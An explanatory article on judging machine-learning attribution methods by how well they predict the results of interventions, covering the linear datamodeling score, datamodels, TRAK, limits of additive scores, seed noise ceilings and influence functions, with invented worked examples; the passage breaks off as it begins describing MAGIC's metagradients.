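# Judging data, component and trajectory attribution by how well they predict the results of interventions

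## Three kinds of attribution and one proposed test

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a trained model's behavior back to its causes, which may be examples in the training data, parts of the model, or particular moments during training. Researchers have built many attribution methods, and methods meant for the same job often disagree. One proposed way to judge all of them is to change the data, the parts or the training process, and check whether the attribution predicted the result.

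### A classifier and its mistake

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Take an image classifier that sorts photographs of animals. A photograph goes in as a grid of pixel values, the model transforms those values through a series of layers, and a score comes out for each possible label: fox, dog, cat and so on. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. For one photograph, of a fox sitting on a lawn, the answer is "dog". (The classifier and its figures are invented for illustration.)

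The model's parameters are set by training. The developers start with random parameter values and a collection of training examples, here photographs that people have labelled. At each step, a program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's answers were. The loss is close to zero when the model strongly favours the right label and large when it favours a wrong one. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and changes the parameter slightly in that direction. The developers stop after thousands or millions of steps, and the trained model keeps the final parameter values. The order of the examples is usually random too, so two runs on the same photographs can produce somewhat different models.

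A component is a group of parameters that does one identifiable piece of a model's calculation. In an image classifier, a typical component is a filter, a small grid of weights that the model slides across the picture and that responds strongly wherever a certain pattern appears, such as an edge at a particular angle or a grassy texture. In a language model, it might be an attention head, a unit that carries information from one word to another. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note that the components of the same model could be whole blocks, single attention heads or even single parameters.

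To explain the fox mistake with an attribution method, a researcher first has to choose a single number to explain, called the model output. It could be the loss on the fox photograph. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues mostly use the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any wrong label, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. If the fox photograph gets 4.1 for "fox" and its highest wrong score is 5.3 for "dog", the model output is −1.2. The researcher then uses attribution to find what made it −1.2 rather than positive.

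### Three places to look for the cause

A researcher who does data attribution looks for an explanation in the training photographs. Perhaps someone labelled forty foxes as dogs, or the collection has thousands of photographs of dogs on lawns and hardly any of foxes on lawns. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a data attribution method as one that gives every training example a score for its importance to the model's output.

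Component attribution assigns scores to parts of the finished model, in this case its filters, rather than to parts of the training run. A filter that responds to grass may contribute strongly to the "dog" score, while one that responds to narrow muzzles contributes too little to the "fox" score.

Trajectory attribution looks separately at each time an example is used in training. Suppose the run lasted 10,000 steps, and one of the mislabelled fox photographs came up in the batch at step 500 and again at step 9,500. Data attribution gives that photograph a single score, while trajectory attribution treats its two appearances as separate events, which may have had quite different effects. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of one appearance exactly. One leaves the example out of the update at that step, continues to the end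 of the run, and subtracts the original final loss on some test example from the new one. This difference is called trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) argues that networks learn in distinct stages, and that the influence of one example on another can change between stages and even reverse its sign. An ordinary dog photograph might improve the classifier's prediction for the fox early on, while the classifier is still learning to tell furry four-legged animals from birds. Later, when it is learning to tell those animals apart, the same photograph might make it more likely to label the fox "dog".

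Researchers do not separate these three kinds of attribution consistently. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods that follow a training run as one family within data attribution. There is still good reason to keep the two apart. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes an item in a dataset from a single occurrence of that item during training, because changing one is not the same as changing the other. Data attribution and component attribution also developed in separate research communities with separate vocabularies (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*).

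### Interventions and counterfactuals

These are all questions about causes, and correlation does not settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Its reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Moving the needle is an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing to see what happens to another. A good intervention is "surgical", meaning that any effect it has on the outcome comes only through the thing the experimenter altered. Giving patients a drug can fail this condition, because being treated may help them recover even when the drug itself does nothing.

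A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as *if those forty foxes had carried the right label, the classifier would have answered "fox"*. Most counterfactuals about the world remain conjecture because we can't rerun the past. With a neural network, however, an experimenter can read and overwrite every parameter, or restart training on different data, and then measure the output. That output is the counterfactual ground truth. The table shows what it takes to obtain it for the fox.

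| Kind of attribution | An intervention on the fox classifier | How to find out the true result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Take forty photographs out of the training set | Train again from the start, then compute the model output |
| Component | Override ten filters, for instance with zeros (an ablation) | Run the altered model once on the fox photograph |
| Trajectory | Leave one photograph out of the batch at step 500 | Restore the model as it stood at step 500 and replay the rest of the run |

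### The general form of the test

Write $I$ for an intervention and $f(I)$ for the model output that the experimenter measures after carrying it out. The attribution method supplies a predictor $g$, and $g(I)$ is its forecast of the same number. The method passes to the extent that

$$g(I) \approx f(I)$$

for interventions that played no part in building $g$.

The experimenter chooses a model output and a family of interventions, such as all removals of 1% of the training photographs. The experimenter then draws a sample from that family, records the forecast for each intervention, carries the interventions out, and computes how well the forecasts agree with the measured results. The test must use unseen interventions because some methods build $g$ by fitting it to measured results, and a fitted $g$ can reproduce those results without predicting any others. Shah and colleagues, whose method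 works by fitting, draw a fresh set of ablations for the test.

Several groups have reached much the same formula from different starting points. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe machine learning as choosing data, training a model and measuring one number. They define predictive data attribution as a function that maps the choice of data to that number without the training step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution "faithful" if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the broadest version, treating any explanation of a network as a simpler stand-in used to answer causal questions about it. The explanation's error is then the average gap between its answers and the true ones, over a declared distribution of questions.

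Running the experiment itself, which amounts to setting $g$ equal to $f$, gives perfect agreement but no insight. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that actually running training would be a perfect simulation but far too slow for exploring many alternatives. Shah and colleagues similarly note that a model's own computation graph is a correct but unsatisfying answer to how its components combine. So $g$ has to take much less compute than $f$ or be much simpler, and preferably both. Most methods make $g$ simple by giving each possible cause a score and adding up the scores.

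The result of the test also depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose a data attribution method forecasts outputs of −1.3, −0.9 and +0.2 for the removal of three different groups of photographs, and retraining gives −1.1, −1.0 and −0.4. Because the forecasts are in the right order, the method would get a perfect score on a measure that depends only on order, such as the linear datamodeling score that Park and colleagues introduced for data attribution. But the method forecast that removing the third group would correct the classifier's mistake, and the retrained classifier still answers "dog".

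### Why inspection was not enough

An alternative is to look at what a method returns and judge whether it makes sense. Park and colleagues accept inspection as a sanity check but call it "often subjective and unreliable", since the visual similarity of two images does not fully capture the influence of one on the other. For the fox, the ten highest-scoring training photographs might all show dogs on green lawns, which would seem to explain the mistake. But a classifier retrained without them may well make the same mistake, because the collection has thousands of similar photographs.

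*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis identified parts of its brain as predictive of the emotions shown. The paper collects similar cases in AI, where methods from several major families produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing. Some of those families rely on interventions, so using interventions somewhere in a method doesn't prevent the problem.

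Explanations in words have the same weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description saying that a model decided to soften bad news, which could be highly plausible and still be untrue of the model. The paper requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise almost anything would count as one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A numerical forecast is directly falsifiable, because the measured value can differ from it.

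The deeper difficulty is that there is no known correct answer to check the scores against. Every parameter of the fox classifier can be inspected, but nobody can read the causes of "dog" off a complete record of its arithmetic. Researchers have tried other substitutes for a known answer. One is to compare scores with a reference quantity, such as the measured effect of removing each training example on its own, but Park and colleagues note that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation for large models. Another is to see whether the scores help with a practical job like finding mislabelled data, but the result may depend too much on the job. Guu and colleagues complained that researchers working on data attribution had not always agreed on a ground truth, and proposed that they all use real training runs. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues listed counterfactual prediction among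 the main criteria of evaluation, together with usefulness in later tasks and the amount of computation required.

### Two questions about the proposal

Scores for data, component and trajectory attribution may not be comparable, even though all three have a test of the same form. The problem arises even within data attribution. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an example's influence has no definite value until someone has fixed the behaviour to explain, the intervention, and the process that turns the intervention into a new model. Removing a photograph and giving it a little more weight are different interventions, and the exact answers for the two can rank the same photographs differently. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* makes a similar point about systems whose later training data depend on what they have already learned, where disagreements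 are usually about which counterfactual is under study rather than the quality of the estimates. Retraining a classifier and setting ten of its filters to zero are even less alike. The function $f$ is different in the two cases, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

The criterion may also fail to single out one account, because several incompatible accounts can match the measurements equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the root of the field's problems. A test on random interventions also rewards a method for being right on average. The forty mislabelled foxes might be the whole reason for the mistake, but a random removal of 1% of the photographs would almost never include all forty, so the test would almost never measure the effect of removing them together.

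## How attribution scores become predictions that can be checked

A data attribution method gives every training example a score, but the scores alone don't predict anything. If a photograph of a dog on a lawn scores 0.5 for the fox mistake, a researcher still needs a rule for using that score to predict the output of a classifier trained on different photographs. Nearly everyone adds up the scores of the examples in the new training set. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well those sums rank retrained models by their outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, call it a standard metric for such methods.

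### Computing the score

Start with a training set of $n$ examples, a test example $q$, and a score $\tau_i(q)$ for each training example $i$.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The drop fraction is $1-\alpha$.
2. Train a new model on each subset and measure its output on $q$. Because training is partly random, researchers usually train several models per subset. Write $\bar f_q(S_j)$ for their average output.
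3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples kept. This sum is the forecast, $g_q(S_j)$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the forecasts and the measured outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of $Q$ test examples, using the same retrained models, and take the average.

In symbols:

$$g_q(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)$$

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\rho\Big(\big(\bar f_q(S_1),\dots,\bar f_q(S_m)\big),\ \big(g_q(S_1),\dots,g_q(S_m)\big)\Big)$$

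Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged the result over 2,000 test examples. Halves are still a common choice, and *LoRIF* (2026) also uses 100 of them. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) instead describes the measured quantity as the change from the output of a model trained on all the data. This doesn't affect the LDS, because subtracting the same number from every output doesn't change their order.

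### A worked example

Suppose the whole training set is four photographs, with scores 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The model output is the same difference between label scores as for the fox, called the margin, so higher is better. There are six ways to keep two photographs. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Photographs kept | Sum of scores | Rank of forecast | Retrained output | Rank of output | $d^2$ |
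|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.1 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS for this test example is

$$1-\frac{6\times 6}{6\times 35}=0.83.$$

Multiplying all four scores by ten changes the sums to 8, 3, 6, 1, 4 and −1. The LDS is still 0.83, because it uses only the order of the forecasts, which hasn't changed. But the forecasts are now badly wrong about size. Keeping photographs 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3 raises the measured output by 0.5, as the original scores predict, whereas the multiplied scores predict a rise of 5.

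The LDS also can't detect a constant error in the scores. Adding 1 to each score raises every sum by 2, because every subset holds two photographs. Photograph 3's score changes from −0.2 (harmful) to 0.8 (helpful), but the LDS stays the same. This happens whenever all the subsets have the same size, as they do in the standard procedure. A high LDS is therefore evidence about which examples help more than others, but it doesn't establish that any particular example helps.

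### Pearson correlation and squared error

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of forecast and output lie to a straight line. In the worked example it is 0.93, higher than the Spearman correlation, because the subsets that the scores put in the wrong order have similar outputs (1.5, 1.4 and 1.2). Pearson correlation takes the size of these differences into account, so the ordering mistakes lower it only slightly. Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't change it, since the points still lie equally close to a line.

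With more subsets the choice between these two correlations hardly matters. Vary and colleagues compared them in 220 settings, covering image classifiers and language models, and found differences of at most about 0.02. The reason is that forecasts and outputs are close to jointly normal, and for jointly normal quantities the two correlations obey a fixed relation:

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

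Squared error detects effects of the wrong size. The scores describe only differences between subsets, so one first adds a constant to the forecasts. With the best constant for each set, the original scores have a mean squared error of 0.076, and the scores multiplied by ten have an error of 6.3. Ignoring the scores and predicting the average output every time would give 0.28. The original scores therefore predict better than the average does, and the multiplied scores predict far worse, although both sets have the same LDS.

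Ranks are still useful because methods produce scores in different units, and a rank correlation lets a researcher compare the methods without first finding a conversion for each. Ranks are also enough for predicting which of two training sets will give the better model, but not for predicting whether a removal would correct the fox mistake.

### From datamodels to TRAK, 2022–2023

The LDS grew out of an experiment on a different question. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, wanted to know whether they could predict the result of training from nothing but the list of examples used. They trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Then, for each test photograph, they fitted one weight per training photograph to the measured margins:

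$$\theta=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which photographs were in subset $j$, so $w^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ is the sum of the weights of the photographs kept. The last term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few training examples. Without this term, a fit to all 300,000 models predicted worse than a fit to 10,000 models with it. The fitted function is called a datamodel.

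On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and measured margins was above 0.99, although there was no obvious reason for a plain sum to predict the result of a calculation as complicated as training a neural network. That correlation pools all the test photographs, so part of it comes from predicting which photographs are easier than others. The LDS removes this effect by computing a correlation for each test example separately and then averaging.

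In 2023, Park and colleagues turned the datamodel into a test for other methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They noted that most attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importances. Some do so by definition, while influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight, do so implicitly because they rest on a first-order approximation in which effects add. It therefore seemed fair to sum any method's scores and grade the result like a datamodel's predictions. Datamodels became a reference point because fitting them comes close to optimising the LDS directly, but they need far too many retrained models for routine use.

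The same paper proposed a cheaper method, TRAK. It begins by replacing the network with a linear approximation near its final parameters. Each example is then represented by its gradient, the list of numbers that describes how the model's output on it would respond to a small change in each parameter. Since there may be millions of parameters, TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection to a much shorter list $\phi$. The problem now looks like logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In TRAK's version, the score of training example $i$ for test example $q$ is

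$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. A training example scores high if its gradient resembles that of the test example, if few other examples pull the model in the same direction, and if the model hasn't yet fully learned it. TRAK averages these quantities over several models trained on random subsets, then shrinks all the scores towards zero so that the smallest vanish.

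On image and text classifiers, TRAK reached an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. This result deserves some caution because Park and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage that gave the highest LDS on a set of trained models, so they partly tuned TRAK to the measure used to evaluate it.

### When effects add up

No attribution method can give the four photographs in the worked example scores that, added in pairs, put all six subsets in the right order. Photographs 1 and 3 give a better result than 1 and 4, so photograph 3 should have a higher score than photograph 4. But 2 and 4 give a better result than 2 and 3, so photograph 3 should also have a lower score than photograph 4. If the outputs are free of training noise, the value of photograph 3 depends on what else is in the training set.

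Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out how much this costs. Suppose each example enters the training set independently with probability $p$. Harmonic analysis splits the output, as a function of which examples are present, into separate pieces:

$$f(S)=a_\varnothing+\sum_i a_i\phi_i+\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}\phi_i\phi_j+\cdots,\qquad \phi_i=\frac{z_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

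Here $z_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't (these $\phi_i$ are unrelated to TRAK's gradients). The first sum contains the effects of single examples, the second the interactions of pairs, and later terms the interactions of larger groups. They proved that the additive scores with the lowest squared error are the average effects of adding each example to a random training set. This minimum error is the sum of the squares of all the interaction coefficients.

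Two small cases show what this means. In the first, two photographs are duplicates, and the classifier is right (output 1) if it trains on at least one of them and wrong (output 0) otherwise. In the second, the classifier is right only if it trains on both. The theorem gives these values:

| | Subsets keep 50% | Subsets keep 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: best score for each photograph | 0.5 | 0.1 |
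| Duplicates: variation that no scores can explain | 33% | 82% |
| Both needed: best score for each photograph | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both needed: variation that no scores can explain | 33% | 5% |

When subsets keep half of the examples, a pair of duplicates gets the same scores as a pair that works only together, though the two relationships are opposites. When subsets keep 90%, each duplicate scores close to zero because the other is usually there to replace it. Removing both examples from the full training set changes the output by 1 in either case, but the 90% scores predict a change of 0.2 for the duplicates and 1.8 for the pair that works only together.

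The error can be very large for larger groups. Saunshi and colleagues consider a prediction that depends on the training set containing enough closely related examples. Suppose the classifier calls the fox a dog whenever more than 20 of the 40 mislabelled foxes are in its training set, and that random subsets keep 90% of the data. One mislabelled fox changes the prediction only if exactly 20 of the other 39 are present, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion. Each therefore gets a score of almost zero, even though removing any 20 of them corrects the mistake.

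Part of the remedy is to choose a better model output. In this example the output jumps between two values. If the probability of the answer instead rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve as related examples are added, it levels off near 1, where removing one example has almost no effect. The log-odds don't level off, and Saunshi and colleagues showed that for such a curve the effects on the log-odds add up exactly. The log-odds are closely related to the margin that Ilyas and colleagues used, which may be why a plain sum worked so well for them.

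Saunshi and colleagues also give a general reason to expect sums of attribution scores to predict outputs well. Two training sets that share many examples will probably produce models that behave alike. Redrawing part of the training set easily breaks an interaction among many examples, so an output that stays stable despite the redrawing can't depend much on such interactions. The same reasoning gives a way to estimate the irreducible error without computing attribution scores, by retraining on pairs of overlapping subsets and measuring how quickly the agreement between the outputs falls as the overlap shrinks.

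They applied this to 1,000 test images and found that the irreducible error was below 10% for almost half of them. But the percentage is relative to the average squared output, including its constant part, so an image with a large average margin will tend to get a low percentage even if the interactions are strong. That may partly explain why they found that sums fit best where the classifiers were confidently right or confidently wrong.

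### When a predictor is better than its scores

If adding is the limitation, one can fit a predictor that doesn't add. In October 2026, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, did this for training sets divided into a small number of groups. With 24 groups there are about 17 million possible subsets, far too many to retrain on, so the predictor has to fill in most of the table of outcomes from a small sample. A tensor network writes that table as a combination of small pieces, which leaves far fewer numbers to fit. In one of their versions, the prediction is a sum of $R$ products,

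$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of groups and $z_j$ records whether group $j$ is present. Because the factors multiply, the effect of one group can depend on all the others.

This raises a difficulty for the LDS, which requires one score per group. Heidari and colleagues used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a group over every order of adding the groups. They give a case with four groups, in which training succeeds if the subset contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. A predictor that uses this rule is exact. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the sum for any two groups is 1/2, although training succeeds on four of the six pairs and fails on the other two. Because the forecasts for the pairs are all equal, they can't be ranked, and the LDS is undefined even though the predictor is exact.

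The same loss appeared in their experiments. They trained small language models from scratch on eight groups of examples that taught simple arithmetic relations. Each question required three relations in sequence, and two interchangeable groups taught each relation. They fitted several datamodels to a sample of 128 outcomes and tested them on unseen subsets of four groups. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the measured results, first for the summed Shapley values (the LDS) and then for each datamodel's own predictions.

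| Datamodel | LDS | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Quadratic (includes pairs) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Kernel regression | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Tensor network (tensor train) | 0.36 | 0.70 |

All four datamodels do about equally poorly on the LDS, but the three nonlinear ones are about twice as good as the linear one when judged by their own predictions. For a nonlinear datamodel, the LDS tests a list of scores derived from it, and deriving those scores can lose the quality of its predictions. Heidari and colleagues recommend measuring the predictions directly, with an error that also reflects the size of the predictions.

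This task was designed to contain strong interactions, so its results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. In another task designed this way, with 24 groups, the tensor network's squared error was about a tenth of the linear datamodel's. For Qwen2-7B, an existing language model fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the share of variation explained rose more modestly, from 58% to 67%. On a news classification task, the simpler nonlinear datamodels did better overall.

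Most data attribution methods can't use any of this. Heidari and colleagues point out that if a method computes one fixed score per example and reuses it for every subset, its predictions are additive no matter how it obtained the scores. This is true of influence functions, TRAK, and also MAGIC, which computes its scores by differentiating through the training run.

### The choice of subsets

The table of duplicates shows that the right scores depend on how much of the data the subsets keep. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect with a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets keep nearly everything, there are always enough similar planes left, so the output barely changes and each plane gets almost no weight, even though together they matter a lot. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, and the fit then divides the effect among its members. An unusual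 photograph that depends on just a few training examples needs larger subsets, because small ones rarely contain those few and the fit tends to spread their effect over many irrelevant examples. No single drop fraction is correct for both photographs, because scores fitted at different fractions measure different things about the data.

The choice of test can also change whether a method appears to work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, tested nine methods both with the LDS and by removing one example at a time. On logistic regression, all nine did better than random scores in both tests. On neural networks, six did better than random on the LDS, but none did when predicting the effect of removing one example. One likely reason is that removing one example among thousands changes the output less than changing the random seed does, so there was little for any method to predict.

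Removing half of the data can still be too little. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, argues that the LDS is unsuitable for attributes that appear in more than half of the training images. Many images with the attribute remain after the removal, and the generator's behaviour may change sharply only once enough of them are removed. The paper instead checks whether the highest-scoring training images contain the attribute. This avoids the problem but returns to judging attributions by resemblance, which the prediction test was supposed to replace.

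A random half of the fox classifier's training set will usually contain between 14 and 26 of the 40 mislabelled foxes, so the LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of a few more or a few fewer of them. Testing a prediction about removing all 40 requires removing them and retraining. Ilyas and colleagues tested predictions this way on CIFAR-10, using datamodels fitted to random halves of the training set. They removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training photographs, and the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, pooled over all groups and test photographs, was 0.98. They also used the datamodels' weights to estimate the smallest removal that would make the classifier get a test photograph wrong. For about half of the 300 test photographs they tried, the estimate was 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training photographs. Retraining without the chosen photographs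 produced the mistake in over 90% of the 300 cases.

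## Predicting one trained model or the average over many

Training is partly random, so Park and colleagues averaged five models per subset. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples, and a different seed gives a different model. The question of what would have happened without a certain photograph can therefore be about one existing classifier, with its own initial parameters and order of photographs, or about the average behavior of classifiers trained on those photographs with different seeds.

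### An example that helps in one run and harms in another

The two answers can be far apart, even for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the target value of one example. Example A has target 1 and example B has target 3. The run uses each example once, and the model's output is the final value of the parameter.

| Order | After the first step | Final output | Final output if A is skipped | Effect of A |
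|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| B, then A | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

In the first run, A pulls the parameter up from 0. In the second run, B has already taken the parameter past A's target, so A pulls it down. A's effect on the first model is +0.25, which answers a question about that model alone. If both orders are equally likely, A's average effect is zero, and this is the relevant figure for someone about to train a new model.

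Seeds matter in realistic training too. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 50 training runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all starting from the same pretrained model except for the last layer. Changing only the seed moved accuracy by about half a percentage point, a difference that computer vision researchers often take for a real improvement. Single behaviours can vary much more than overall accuracy. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their seed all produced the behaviour under study, but at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

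### The highest score a perfect forecast can get

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error in a forecast. Let $f(S)$ be the output after training on the examples in $S$ with a random seed, and let $\mu(S)$ be its average over all seeds. A forecast $g(S)$ that depends only on the data has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb E\big[(g(S)-f(S))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(g(S)-\mu(S)\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(f(S)-\mu(S))^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

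There is no third term because the deviations of $f(S)$ from its mean average to zero. Suppose the fox classifier is retrained on a certain set of photographs, and its output averages −1.0 over seeds with a variance of 0.09. A forecast of −1.2 has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The best possible forecast, −1.0, still has an expected squared error of 0.09, which no attribution method can reduce.

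The irreducible part also limits the correlation that a method can reach, and one can work out this noise ceiling exactly. Let $V_g$ be the variance of $\mu(S)$ from one subset to another, which is due to the data. Let $V_e$ be the variance between seeds on the same subset. An experimenter who averages $k$ runs per subset measures $\mu(S)+e$, where the leftover noise $e$ has variance $V_e/k$ and is unrelated to $\mu(S)$. A perfect predictor of the average forecasts $\mu(S)$. Its covariance with the measured value is $V_g$, so its correlation is

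$$\frac{V_g}{\sqrt{V_g}\,\sqrt{V_g+V_e/k}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_g}{V_g+V_e/k}}.$$

With $V_g=1$ and $V_e=3$, the ceiling on the Pearson correlation is 0.50 for one run per subset and 0.87 for nine. For jointly normal quantities, the Spearman ceilings are nearly the same, 0.48 and 0.86.

The noise is also unrelated to an imperfect method's forecasts, so the method's measured correlation equals its correlation with the true averages multiplied by the ceiling. For example, a method that scores 0.40 against single runs, where the ceiling is 0.50, has a correlation of 0.80 with the averages. An LDS without the ceiling is hard to interpret, and scores from experiments with different $k$ aren't comparable.

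The ceiling also depends strongly on the drop fraction $p$, the share of the training data that the experimenter removes. If the examples' effects are additive, $V_g$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The table uses a fixed $V_e$ of 3 and a training set of 50,000 examples.

| Removed in each retraining | $V_g$ | Ceiling, one run | Ceiling, nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
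| 1% of the examples | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| One example | 0.00008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The experimenter would need to average about 230 runs per subset in the second row, and more than 100,000 in the third, to bring the ceiling back to 0.87. Noise on this scale would explain the *dattri* results for single examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* likewise describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025).

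Measurements of single examples support this. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers with and without each example, ten times each, and also used the last five checkpoints of every run. They then tested whether each training image's effect on each test image differed from zero. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the initial parameters were random and 0.49 when only the order of the examples varied. A calibrated test would average about 0.5 if no training image had any effect. On the simpler task of telling three handwritten digits apart, the average was 0.33 with random initial parameters but only 0.025 when just the order varied, so most of the noise in that task came from initialisation. These training sets were tiny, and one image among 50,000 would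 normally matter even less. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs with a consistent effect, and recommend trusting attributions only for those.

Estimating $V_e$ requires repeated training on the same data, which usually takes too much compute for a large language model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final result over runs with different seeds, and data-order noise as the same quantity over runs with different data orders. It proposes measuring the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run instead. This takes much less compute, but all those checkpoints come from the same initial parameters, so it can't directly measure how the results would vary with other initial parameters.

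### Differentiating through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise with single-model attribution. The experimenter fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, then asks how the same run would have turned out with different training data. Because the output depends only on the data, the irreducible error is zero and a perfect method could score 1.

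The question still needs a convention for removing a photograph. If a photograph is removed from the batch at step 500, the next one in line could take its place, which would shift every later batch. The usual choice is to give the removed photograph a weight of zero, so that all the others stay in their original batches.

Weights also make it possible to use calculus. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 means normal use and 0 means removal. The influence function is the derivative of the final output with respect to these weights, and it gives the forecast

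$$g(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\beta_i\,(w_i-1),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=\mathbf 1}.$$

Removing a group of examples changes the forecast by minus the sum of their $\beta_i$.

Statisticians have long had a formula for the influence function of models whose loss has a single minimum. If training reaches that minimum, removing example $i$ from $N$ examples changes the parameters by approximately $\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Most methods for neural networks still use a version of the formula, but they approximate $H$ because it is far too large to compute in full.

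MAGIC computes the derivative without assuming that training has reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to it, from the last step back to the first. The result is a metagradient, a derivative with respect to a choice made before training. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ (the parameters and whatever else the training procedure stores), $B_t$ for the batch, and $h_t$ for the update rule:

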